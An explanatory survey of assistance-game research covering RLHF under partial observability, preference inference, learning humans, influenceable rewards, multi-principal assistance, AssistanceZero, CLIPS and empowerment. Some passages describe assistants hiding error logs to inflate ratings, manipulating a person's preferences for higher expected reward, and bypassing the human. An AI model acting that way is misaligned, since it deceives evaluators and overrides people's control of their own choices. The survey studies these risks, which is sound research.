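| 1 | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| 2 | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| 3 | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

This is a rescaled version of an example by Garber and colleagues, with one payoff changed from 2 to 3 because always waiting would otherwise tie for best in the middle row below. The best the players can do depends on how many different messages the assistant can send before it acts:

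| Messages available | What the assistant does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always waits | 5.00 |
| Two | Waits after X or Y, acts without asking after Z | 6.58 |
| Three | Always waits | 6.92 |

Without messages, she allows the action only when she observes 4. With two messages, the assistant does best to use one for X and the other for Y, where a mistake lowers the payoff by 20. It has no message left for Z, where acting lowers the payoff by at most 2, so it acts without her. With three messages, it can tell her everything and leave every decision to her. More communication never lowers the expected payoff in optimal play, but a designer who adds a narrow channel to make an assistant more deferential may make it less so.

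The pairs in these examples coordinate perfectly. Garber and colleagues also model a human who infers nothing from the assistant's decision to ask her, which is closer to how people play when they can't agree on a plan beforehand. Giving her more information can still make the assistant defer to her less, and it can now lower the payoff too. In one example, letting her distinguish between two situations reduces the payoff from 1/2 to 1/3, so an assistant that chose what to show her would have a reason to show her less.

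Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the human may harm her even though it maximises her expected payoff in these games, because that payoff may not capture everything she cares about, such as keeping control. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

### When the objective is a rating

RLHF also relies on people who may see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) identifies two ways this goes wrong. In *deceptive inflation*, the system makes its work look better than it is. In *overjustification*, it gives up real reward to make good work look good, for example by filling a log with details the user doesn't want.

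The installation example shows the difference from an assistance game. Suppose evaluators score a visible success 1 and a visible error 0, and score an empty log by their estimate of the probability that the installation worked. They think an empty log conceals an error 20% of the time, so they give it 0.8, although the installation actually fails half the time. If the eventual user shares their belief, she will run her experiment after seeing an empty log, because her expected payoff is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.

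| | Average rating | Average reward for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Show the log | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hide the log | 0.8 | −0.5 |

Training on the ratings favours hiding the log, while the best assistant in the game shows it. If the evaluators knew the true failure rate, they would rate an empty log 0.5, and hiding the log would gain nothing. Lang and colleagues model this kind of belief in their own example as the probability that the evaluator infers a hidden error from an empty log.

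Emmons and colleagues point out that RLHF can be described as a partially observable assistance game, in which the human sees pairs of attempts and can only say which she prefers. The failure comes from treating her choice as a judgement of what happened rather than of what she saw. They also cite two experimental papers from 2024, by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, as evidence that training on human feedback can teach language models to mislead people.

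### Telling helpful hiding from deception

A single act of hiding information isn't enough to tell which kind it is. An assistant might remove an incompatible version from a list or an error from a log. In both cases the user sees less, and the formal definition counts the action as interference.

An observer who knew the assistant's policy could test an edited screen by asking whether a user who also knew the policy would learn more from it than from the unedited screen. She would learn more from the filtered list of versions and less when the log is hidden. The false list of computers fails the test too, even though the assistant used it to serve her better. The observer would also need to know what the assistant knew at the time, because a list that omits incompatible versions looks the same as one that omits versions for another reason.

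A developer could instead give the assistant an easy way to tell the user what it knows and to hear what she wants. An assistant that hid things only to communicate would then have no need to hide them. One trained on ratings would still gain by hiding errors, as long as evaluators couldn't see those errors. Whether the hiding stopped would be evidence of the assistant's motive but not proof, because the theorems show only that some optimal pair of policies involves no interference, and a helpful assistant might keep using a filter that works.

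Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when information is being left out and let them override the omission. For the CUDA list, the assistant could add a line noting that seven incompatible versions are hidden, with a button to show them. An assistant trained on ratings might leave out that line too, so a separate program would have to record what the assistant hid.

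## When the human errs, is still learning, changes or is one of several

To learn from what a person does, an assistant needs a rule that connects her wishes to her actions. In most of the games described so far, the designer supplied that rule. The person also knew what she wanted, her wishes didn't change, and the assistant had only her to serve. Real people often don't fit this description.

### Telling wishes from mistakes

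Suppose an assistant sees someone order pancakes instead of an omelette every morning. She probably likes pancakes better, but other explanations fit just as well:

| Her reward for pancakes | Her reward for an omelette | How she chooses | What she orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Takes the best option | Pancakes |
| −1 | 1 | Takes the worst option | Pancakes |
| 0 | 0 | Takes pancakes out of habit | Pancakes |

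In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. For any reward function and any policy, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

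More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. If waffles appear on the menu and she orders them, the observer can extend each row of the table to cover waffles. The assistant also has no safe policy, because whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function.

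Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't show what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any correct explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the person's policy, and the strange explanations contain little else. The habit explanation, for example, is just the policy with a reward of zero. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the program's length, so an explanation in which she wants the exact opposite is about as simple as the true one.

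A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the realistic explanation is short.

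The Boltzmann formula has the same ambiguity because it uses the reward only in the product β · r. A person with β = 1 and reward r therefore behaves exactly like one with β = −1 and reward −r. Designers assume that β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they like. This is sensible, but designers cannot confirm it from a person's choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption *normative*, and argue that people must share many of them, since people often agree about who is acting irrationally. In their example, Alice is playing poker and holds a hand that loses only if Bob has two particular cards. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Examining the steps of her reasoning could show which explanation is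 right, but only if the observer knew what each step referred to, which is much harder with a brain than with a labelled computer program.

Asking people which of their choices were mistakes doesn't fully solve the problem either. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

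In an assistance game, the normative assumption is the human's policy, π_H, which specifies how she would act for each θ. The designer can weaken this assumption without dropping it. For example, an algorithm can start from a roughly rational planner and adjust it to fit the data, an approach that Armstrong and Mindermann consider promising.

### Inferring what the user has forgotten

If the assistant already knows the person's goal, it can learn about her errors instead. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) do this by modelling a user who acts sensibly on what she remembers, but whose memories can disappear.

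Their simulated user walks through a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and she has to reach the arm of the maze that has the same object. At each step, every stored sighting of the object disappears with probability d. The best behaviour depends on d:

- With d = 0, she looks once and goes straight to the right arm.
- With d = 0.4, she looks several times before leaving.
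- With d = 0.7, she sets off, forgets, and goes back to check.
- With d = 1, she doesn't look at all and guesses.

Looking repeatedly makes sense for a forgetful person. At d = 0.4, the chance that she still remembers a single sighting after three steps is 0.6³, or about 22%. With three such sightings, the chance that she remembers at least one is about 52%. An observer who assumed she had a perfect memory might conclude that she likes being in the room.

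To estimate d, the assistant considers eleven possible values from 0 to 1. For each value, it simulates many versions of what the user might now remember. It gives more weight to the values that make her latest action likely. Two values can fit equally well for a while. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the assistant took some time to rule out 0.6. On average, its error fell by 90% within 45 steps.

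Zhu and colleagues then let an assistant choose between doing nothing, reminding the user of what she saw for a small penalty, and telling her where to go for a larger one. It learned to mostly leave users with good memories alone and to give moderately forgetful users more reminders and directions. Users with d of 0.9 or more got more directions, since they would probably forget a reminder at once.

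These results all come from simulated users. The assistant knew the goal, how the maze worked and the form of the user's forgetting, so all it had to learn about her was one number and what she currently remembered. A real assistant would often have to learn the user's goal at the same time, which would again make it hard to tell whether an action reflected her wishes or a mistake.

### Someone who is still finding out what she likes

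People often don't know whether they like something until they try it. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study how to help someone in this position. A *multi-armed bandit* is a standard model of learning by trial and error. It has several options, called arms after the levers on slot machines, and each gives random rewards with its own average. The arms could be four unfamiliar breakfasts. Each morning:

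1. The human asks for one of them, based on what she has eaten before and how much she liked it.
2. The assistant sees her request, then serves that breakfast or a different one.
3. She eats it and finds out how much she likes it, but the assistant doesn't.

Regret here is the total reward the pair lose by not having the best breakfast every day.

An assistant can easily help someone who already knows what she likes and only occasionally asks for the wrong thing. If it serves whatever she has asked for most often, the total expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. With two breakfasts whose average rewards differ by 0.5, and a human who asks for the better one 90% of the time, the limit is 1.25. For anyone who has to learn from the rewards themselves, regret in some cases grows without limit, at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

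The same rule can fail badly with someone who is still learning. Suppose a familiar breakfast is always worth 0.5, while a new one is worth 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, independently each morning. The human tries the new one first, then asks for whichever has the better average so far. In a fifth of cases her first taste is bad, so she goes back to the familiar breakfast and never asks for the new one again. An assistant that serves her most frequent request, or her latest one if there is a tie, never serves it again either. The pair then lose an average of 0.3 every morning, because the assistant treats requests based on one unlucky taste as a settled preference.

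Chan and colleagues prove that an assistant can avoid this outcome if the human requests the option with the best average to date more often than any other option. To do so, it can usually serve the option she has requested most often, but occasionally serve each option regardless of her requests, doing this less and less often without ever stopping. The average regret per round then approaches zero.

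A person who learns badly alone can still be easy to help. Suppose each breakfast is either good or bad, and she asks for the same dish after a good breakfast and a different dish after a bad one. Alone, she would abandon even the best dish every time it disappointed her. But the assistant can infer from each new request whether the last breakfast was good. It can therefore learn as if it had tasted the food itself, and the pair can do as well as the best possible learner.

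What matters is how much the human's requests reveal. To be wrong at most a fraction f of the time with N options, the assistant needs her requests to carry at least

(1 − f) · log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which option is best. With 16 options and an error rate of 10%, that is 2.6 bits.

### What happens when the assistant ignores her learning

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas with four options, 50 rounds and five simulated ways of learning. They trained one assistant for each, and another for a human who already knows the best option and sometimes makes a random choice. The table shows how much the total reward changed compared with no assistance:

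| How the human learns | Assistant has the right model | Assistant assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best so far, sometimes at random | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a good result, switches after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that could still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

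An assistant that ignored the human's learning was worse than no help in every case but one. The near-optimal learner did slightly worse with help even when the assistant had the right model, which the team attributed to imperfect training of the assistant.

An assistant with the wrong model of how the human learns still usually did better than one that ignored learning. The assistant trained for the first learner in the table helped all of the first four learners, but the assistant trained for the near-optimal learner made four of the five worse off.

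In another version, the assistant had to choose each round between acting and letting the human act. It learned to try the options for her first, so that she could find out what she liked, then to watch what she chose, and finally to take over and choose her favourite. An assistant that assumed she already knew her preferences skipped the first stage.

The simulated humans followed simple formulas, and nothing in their world changed except what they knew. The team had begun with a more general model, but planning in it was difficult because the assistant had to track a belief about the human's beliefs. The first author later felt that reducing the model to bandits had removed most of what made it interesting. He also thought that nobody in AI safety had really built on the paper, mainly because assistance games had never caught on.

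### When the assistant can change what she wants

A person who is learning discovers preferences they already had, but preferences can also change, and an assistant can influence how. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting the reward function change during the task, partly in response to the assistant's actions. The designer then has to decide which version of the person's preferences should count.

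Suppose a person enjoys cooking, and her assistant could gradually change her tastes. The weekly rewards might be:

| What the assistant does | By her present tastes | By her later tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her tastes alone | 10 | 10 |
| Gets her used to ready meals | 4 | 15 |
| Helps her learn to like vegetables | 8 | 14 |

She might welcome the vegetables and object to the ready meals, but simple rules don't distinguish between them. The assistant should get her used to ready meals if her later tastes count, but leave her alone if her present tastes count. It should also leave her alone if a change must be no worse by either standard, though she would then miss a change she would have welcomed.

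Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining the assistant's objective and found that each either encouraged unwanted influence or was too cautious. They also examined how far ahead the assistant should plan. Planning only for today's reward is a partial solution. It removes the incentive to shape the person's future tastes, but the assistant may still shape them by accident, and it can't help with anything that takes longer than a day.

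Armstrong and Mindermann show how an assistant could come to override what someone wants even if it thinks her wishes probably haven't changed. Suppose she can get 6 by her real preferences if left alone. The assistant can instead manipulate her into pursuing something very easy to get. This is worth 5 by her real preferences, but would be worth 100 if she truly wanted the new thing. If the assistant gives that possibility a probability of ε, it expects

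100ε + 5(1 − ε)

from manipulating her. This is more than 6 whenever ε is above about 1%. The same problem can arise without the unlikely possibility, because an assistant that could make an irrational person pursue her own goals perfectly would gain by taking control of her. The model gives no value to her right to make her own decisions, unless her reward function already includes it.

### Several people and one assistant

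A human has no reason to mislead an assistant that serves only her, but an assistant that serves several people has to compromise, and each of them can gain by influencing the compromise.

Fickinger and colleagues (2020) call this a *multi-principal assistance game* and point out that impossibility theorems about voting apply to it. One such theorem, by Gibbard and Satterthwaite, covers voting rules that don't use chance and can choose among at least three options. Unless such a rule simply follows one person, a voter can sometimes gain by misrepresenting her preferences.

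Fickinger and colleagues study a game in which people first choose options for themselves and the assistant then acts for the whole group, aiming for the highest total reward. A person who misrepresents her preferences gives up some of her own reward, because she has to live with the option she chose. Suppose five people share a house and the assistant serves the dish that the most people chose, tossing a coin if there is a tie. Two choose soup and two choose stew. Ann, the fifth, values curry at 10, soup at 6 and stew at 0.

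| | Ann's own meal | Each shared meal, on average |
|---|---|---|
| She honestly chooses curry | 10 | 3 |
| She pretends to prefer soup | 6 | 6 |

Ann does better by being honest if there is one shared meal, by 13 to 12, but better by pretending if there are two, by 18 to 16. What Ann loses by sending a false signal therefore discourages her only if the assistant won't rely on the signal for long. Fickinger and colleagues propose a method in which the people share control of the system, so that the assistant can learn from how each person uses that control while working towards the highest total reward.

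Even with honest people, the total depends on how the assistant compares one person's rewards with another's. Suppose Ann values curry at 10 and soup at 6, while Ben values curry at 0 and soup at 3. Curry then has the higher total, 10 against 9. If Ben's rewards are all doubled, soup has the higher total, 12 against 10. Doubling his rewards doesn't change what he would choose for himself, so the assistant can't learn the right scale from his choices. The scale wouldn't matter if the assistant served only one person.

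### Wishes that don't fit on one scale

A single person can also have conflicting goals. The games in earlier sections give her one reward function, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. Benavoli and colleagues argue that an assistant should instead allow for *incomplete* preferences, where neither option is better and they aren't equally good either.

Suppose someone cares about taste and health but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. Each time she has to choose, she gives taste a weight that varies around an average of one half, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and gives health the rest. Pancakes are 3 points better than an omelette on taste and 2 points worse on health, so their average advantage is 0.5. By the formula that Benavoli and colleagues derive, she chooses pancakes about 84% of the time.

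An assistant that assumes she has a single reward function will treat her choices of omelettes as mistakes. But if pancakes were better on both goals, by 0.6 on taste and 0.4 on health, their average advantage would still be 0.5 and she would choose them almost every time. Her choices vary because her goals conflict, but the Boltzmann formula predicts errors only from the difference in total value.

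An assistant that is certain about what a person wants has no reason to defer to her if she seems to make mistakes. The same problem can affect RLHF when raters have to choose between two answers even if they consider neither better. Benavoli and colleagues would let people say that they can't choose, and have the assistant keep a separate score for each goal. The assistant would compare actions on these scores without adding them up, and treat one action as better than another only if it wins on the separate scores. They prove that no other action is then better than deferring to a rational human, but some actions may be incomparable with deferring, which leaves the assistant undecided.

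Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, doubts that separate scores solve the problem. The assistant eventually has to act, and must then weigh the goals against each other, choose arbitrarily or ask the person every time. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. On this view, an assistance game goes wrong as soon as it assumes that a utility function exists, before the assistant has learned anything.

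His other main objection is that the meaning of values changes as AI changes the world. When designers first write "get the user's consent" into a system, they may mean explicit approval. Later, the assistant may become so close to its users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. He argues that any fixed description of human values will eventually fail in this way, and he includes assistance games among the methods that rely on such a description.

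Defenders of assistance games can reply that Θ may contain far more than simple goals. A reward parameter can describe wishes that depend on the situation, on earlier events, or on how the person gave her approval. The assistant also keeps updating its belief while it works, so it doesn't have to settle on one description of her values in advance.

This reply answers the objection about consent only if Θ already includes the distinction between free and manipulated approval, because the assistant can't learn a wish that is missing from Θ. It doesn't answer Berlin's objection, since every θ still assigns one number to each outcome.

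## Assistants trained in large games and tested with people

Until recently, researchers could solve only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, a team at Berkeley trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and then tested it with people. The game is a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of cubic blocks.

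### A house that only one player can see

The human has to build a house, and only she can see the blueprint, which is the reward parameter θ. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each cell holds one of ten types of block, including air. At each step, both players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. That makes over 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment.

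The reward depends on the edit distance, which is the smallest number of placements and breaks that would turn the current world into the house. Both players gain 1 point when an action reduces the distance by one and lose 1 point when an action increases it by one. The assistant can do some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, while knowing little about the house, but others, such as adding the final decorations, require detailed knowledge. The blueprints came from houses people had built for an earlier study, and the team tested assistants only on houses not used in their training.

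The team fixed a model of the human, which turns the game into an assistance POMDP, and then looked for the assistant's best response to that model.

### Why a standard algorithm learned to do nothing

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that runs many games and makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. An assistant trained with PPO worked well when it could see the blueprint, but built 0% of the house when it could not.

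The team blames the noisy reward. Suppose the assistant has correctly worked out that a cell is part of a wall with probability 0.6 and is otherwise air. Placing a wall block there gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, but loses a point 40% of the time. The human's successes and mistakes also count towards the shared reward, so the assistant can't easily tell what its own block contributed. Early in training it knows nothing about houses, so most of its blocks are wrong. The clearest pattern in the data is that placing and breaking blocks loses points, so the assistant stops doing either before it learns to predict anything.

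The team tried removing the network's memory, rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, and adding a training signal for choosing the right type of block. With all three changes, the assistant built 7.2% of the house. But rewarding it only for its own actions changes the game, and the team warns that such an assistant might have a reason to stop the human from placing blocks so it could place them itself.

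### Predicting the house, then planning

The team's own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, learns to predict the house separately from learning how to act. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level by searching through possible continuations of the game. AlphaZero can work out what each move leads to because it knows the rules. In an assistance game, the next state also depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on θ. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network that reads the history of the game and has four outputs:

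- a policy, which gives a probability for each action the assistant could take
- a value, which estimates the discounted reward still to come
- a prediction of θ, which gives a probability for each type of block in each cell
- a prediction of the human's next action.

The third output is the assistant's belief, expressed as 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities instead of one for each of the 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. This leaves out how cells depend on each other, for example that a roof is either all brick or all wood. But the reward for a block depends only on its own cell, so the assistant can still calculate what each block is worth on average.

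To choose an action, the algorithm repeats the following search, 100 times per move during training:

1. From the current history h, it picks the assistant action a_R with the highest value of

   Q(h, a_R) + c · π(a_R | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a_R))

   where Q is the average value the search has found for the action so far, π is the network's policy, N(h, a_R) is how often the search has tried the action from h, and N(h) is the total for all actions. The second term favours actions that the policy rates highly but the search has rarely tried, and c sets its weight.
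2. It draws a human action from the network's prediction and works out the resulting world.
3. It estimates the reward for the step by averaging over the predicted θ.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it has not seen before. There it runs the network again and uses the value output to estimate the rest of the game.
5. It updates Q for every action along the path.

The network predicts the house again after each simulated human action, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn by watching the human.

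After each batch of games, the algorithm adjusts the network to reduce a weighted sum of five terms. The first is the difference between the policy and the choices the search made. The second is the squared error of the value estimate. The third is large when the network gave a low probability to the actual house, and the fourth is large when it gave a low probability to the action the human took. The fifth penalises predictions of the house that move far from the network's predictions during the game, which keeps it from overfitting to the latest houses.

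The assistant never sees the blueprint, but the training program does, so it can correct the network's predictions directly. This alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the team also tried training PPO to predict the house, and that assistant still built less than 3% of it. AssistanceZero also plans with its predictions. The following results are averages over 1,000 test games with a simulated human:

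| Assistant | House completed | Human's placements and breaks | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when the team switched off the search after training and used only the network's policy, so the search was mainly useful for training the network. A version without memory built nothing useful.

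### Choosing a simulated human

An assistant trained with an unrealistic human model may be useless to real people. The team recorded 18 building sessions by five people, half of them alone and half with an experienced player as assistant, and compared eight models of the human. Two models only maximised reward. Three imitated the recordings, and three combined imitation with search, a method called piKL. The table shows the two reward-maximising models and the versions of the other two types that used all 18 recordings:

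| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The prediction error is the cross-entropy, the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to each action that people took when building alone. With natural logarithms, an error of 1.98 means the model typically assigned the person's actual action a probability of about 14%. The AlphaZero model typically assigned it about 0.1%.

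The reward-maximising models built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. The PPO version approximates Boltzmann rationality, the usual formula for human error, so its results are also evidence against that formula. The imitation model predicted actions best but built too slowly, apparently because its mistakes accumulated. One odd action leads to a situation that the recordings don't cover, where the next action is likely to be worse.

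In piKL, the search starts from the imitation model's probabilities and looks for actions that also make progress on the house. A setting controls how much weight goes to imitation and how much to reward. With more weight on reward, the model built faster than people and predicted their actions less well. With more weight on imitation, it built too slowly. The team trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with reward-maximising models did worst.

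None of these simulated humans teaches strategically, by working out which block would give the assistant the most information. In the paper's formal model, the human's actions depend only on the state of the world and θ. The paper cites the 2016 paper on CIRL for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form, but in the 2016 result her action can also depend on the assistant's belief, which makes teaching possible. The search in piKL also plans as if the assistant will do nothing. The imitation part does see the history of the game, so it could copy any teaching habits in the nine recordings with an assistant.

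### The test with 16 people

The team compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on the way companies train language models. The "pretrained" assistant learned to predict human actions from 10,000 simulated games without seeing the blueprints, much as a code-completion tool learns from existing programs. The second started from the pretrained network, and the team then fine-tuned it to copy the experienced player who had assisted in the recordings. This corresponds to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the step that usually comes before RLHF. With the piKL human, the results were:

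| Assistant | House completed | Human's placements and breaks | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The fine-tuned assistant was trained on only nine sessions of expert help, while AssistanceZero was trained on about 8 million steps of simulated play. A company with many more examples of good assistance might get better results from fine-tuning.

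In the human study, 16 participants each built one house five times. The first time was for practice. They then built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in an order that the team varied to cancel out the effect of practice. Participants did not know which assistant they had. They rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
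|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer placements and breaks with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it built the walls too high and the participant broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would break the rest.

The study shows that an assistant trained entirely with a simulated human can help real people, but the task suited the method. Participants had an exact blueprint on the screen, so they always knew what they wanted, and every wrong block was easy to undo.

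The study also didn't include an assistant trained with full RLHF, so it doesn't show that an assistance game produces better assistants than RLHF. The team explains that RLHF normally compares single actions, and more than half of the assistant's actions are movements, which are hard to judge in isolation. They add that in language models, fine-tuning alone often performs almost as well as RLHF.

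### Combining words with actions

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant called CLIPS that learns from what a person says as well as what she does, whereas the Minecraft players could not talk to their assistant. CLIPS models her as planning for both players and then describing part of the plan. For each possible goal, it works out such a plan and picks out the important steps. A language model then estimates how likely she would be to describe those steps in the words she used.

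Bayes' rule combines the evidence from a person's actions and words. Suppose she is equally likely to want either of two gems, one yellow and one blue. If her steps so far are three times as likely if she wants the yellow gem, and her request for "the red key" is twice as likely, the odds are 6 to 1 in favor of yellow, a probability of about 86%. The assistant can then fetch the red key that leads to the yellow gem, even if there are three red keys on the map.

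The assistant must not treat its own behaviour as evidence about the human player's goal. If it has stood still so far and assumes that both players are following her plan, it will conclude that she wants something she can get without help. CLIPS avoids this by inferring her goal only from her actions and words.

The team tested CLIPS with simulated humans on 30 puzzles with keys, doors and four gems, and on 25 household tasks. They also asked 100 people to watch the puzzles and guess the goal. The average probability given to the true goal was:

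| | Puzzles | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – |
| Human observers | 0.67 | – |

In one household task, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for the forks and knives, and the assistant has to infer that she wants three of each. In the puzzles, the methods that used only part of the evidence or took the instruction literally needed 26% to 68% more steps than CLIPS to reach the goal. GPT-4V was an early model that could read images, so its score is weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

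CLIPS has to list every possible goal, which would be infeasible for the Minecraft houses. It also uses the same shortcut as Fern and colleagues, so it assigns no value to asking questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest adding clarifying questions as a next step.

### Giving people more options instead of inferring a goal

Any assistant that infers a goal can infer the wrong one. Some researchers therefore train assistants to increase the person's *empowerment*, which is how much her actions can affect what happens. In a predictable world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states she could reach within a fixed number of steps. Someone who can reach four rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. Opening doors to four more rooms raises it to 3 bits, while opening a second door to a room she can already reach adds nothing.

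Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, compared this approach with goal inference in a small grid. A simulated person starts in the centre with heavy blocks on all four sides, and only the assistant can move them:

| Assistant | Person reaches the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
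| Infers the goal from every cell in the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The goal-inferring assistants failed when they put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither moved again. The empowering assistant never made this mistake, but the person took nearly twice as long to reach the goal as with an assistant that had the right candidate goals.

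Du's team also tested the idea with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the flags. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with a copilot trained only on the game's reward, and 33% with one that also received a bonus for empowerment. The bonus was a rough estimate of empowerment, based on how widely the lander's final position varied in ten random simulations. It led the copilot to steady the craft, which made it easier to steer. When the bonus was too large, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing.

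*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures how much a person's current action reveals about future states, given how she and the assistant actually behave. Counting every state she could reach, by contrast, includes many that she would never choose. In all three kitchens of the cooking game Overcooked, the method scored higher than an assistant that inferred rewards. But that assistant was a weak baseline, since it did no better than one that acted at random in two of the kitchens and was barely ahead in the third. The human was again a simulation, trained to imitate people.

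The paper also proves that high empowerment guarantees a certain level of average reward, but only if the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states and the assistant plans far enough ahead. Real goals are not spread evenly. The paper gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which will leave them fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that maximised their options would discourage them from having the child. An assistant in an assistance game also has a reason to keep options open while it is uncertain, but it gives more weight to the options the person is more likely to want.

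Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to code completion. When the next piece of code is predictable, typing it gives the programmer little control over the result, so the assistant should write it and stop at the next real decision. To build the training data, the method cuts an existing program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely the following text is. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four tokens, or pieces of text, have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.6. The first three multiply to 0.91, and including the fourth lowers the product to 0.55, so the suggestion stops after three.

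In a double-blind study, 18 programmers tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens:

| | Empowerment | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

By these figures, the average programmer accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the untrained one. The trained assistant was still more popular, probably because it interrupted people less with unwanted suggestions. The study used only competitive programming problems and did not include an assistant that tries to infer the programmer's goal.

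### From Minecraft to conversation

*AssistanceZero* ends with a proposal for training chat assistants. The actions would be messages, and the state would be the conversation so far. The reward parameter would be a written description of a task, such as "plan a cheap weekend in Lisbon for someone who hates museums". One language model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge whether the conversation had achieved the task. The assistant would see only the messages. For a coding assistant, hidden tests could replace the judge.

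*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a similar, later system called UserRL. It trains assistants on travel planning and puzzles through conversations with simulated users and rewards them for completing the task.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, come close to the full proposal. They took real conversations with chatbots and had a language model summarise what each user wanted. A simulated user and two judges saw this summary, but the assistant did not. After up to five exchanges, the judges scored the conversation from 0 to 10, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the assistant on the average score. The assistant was an ordinary language model with 3 billion parameters. Unlike AssistanceZero, it did not separately predict the goal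 or use tree search.

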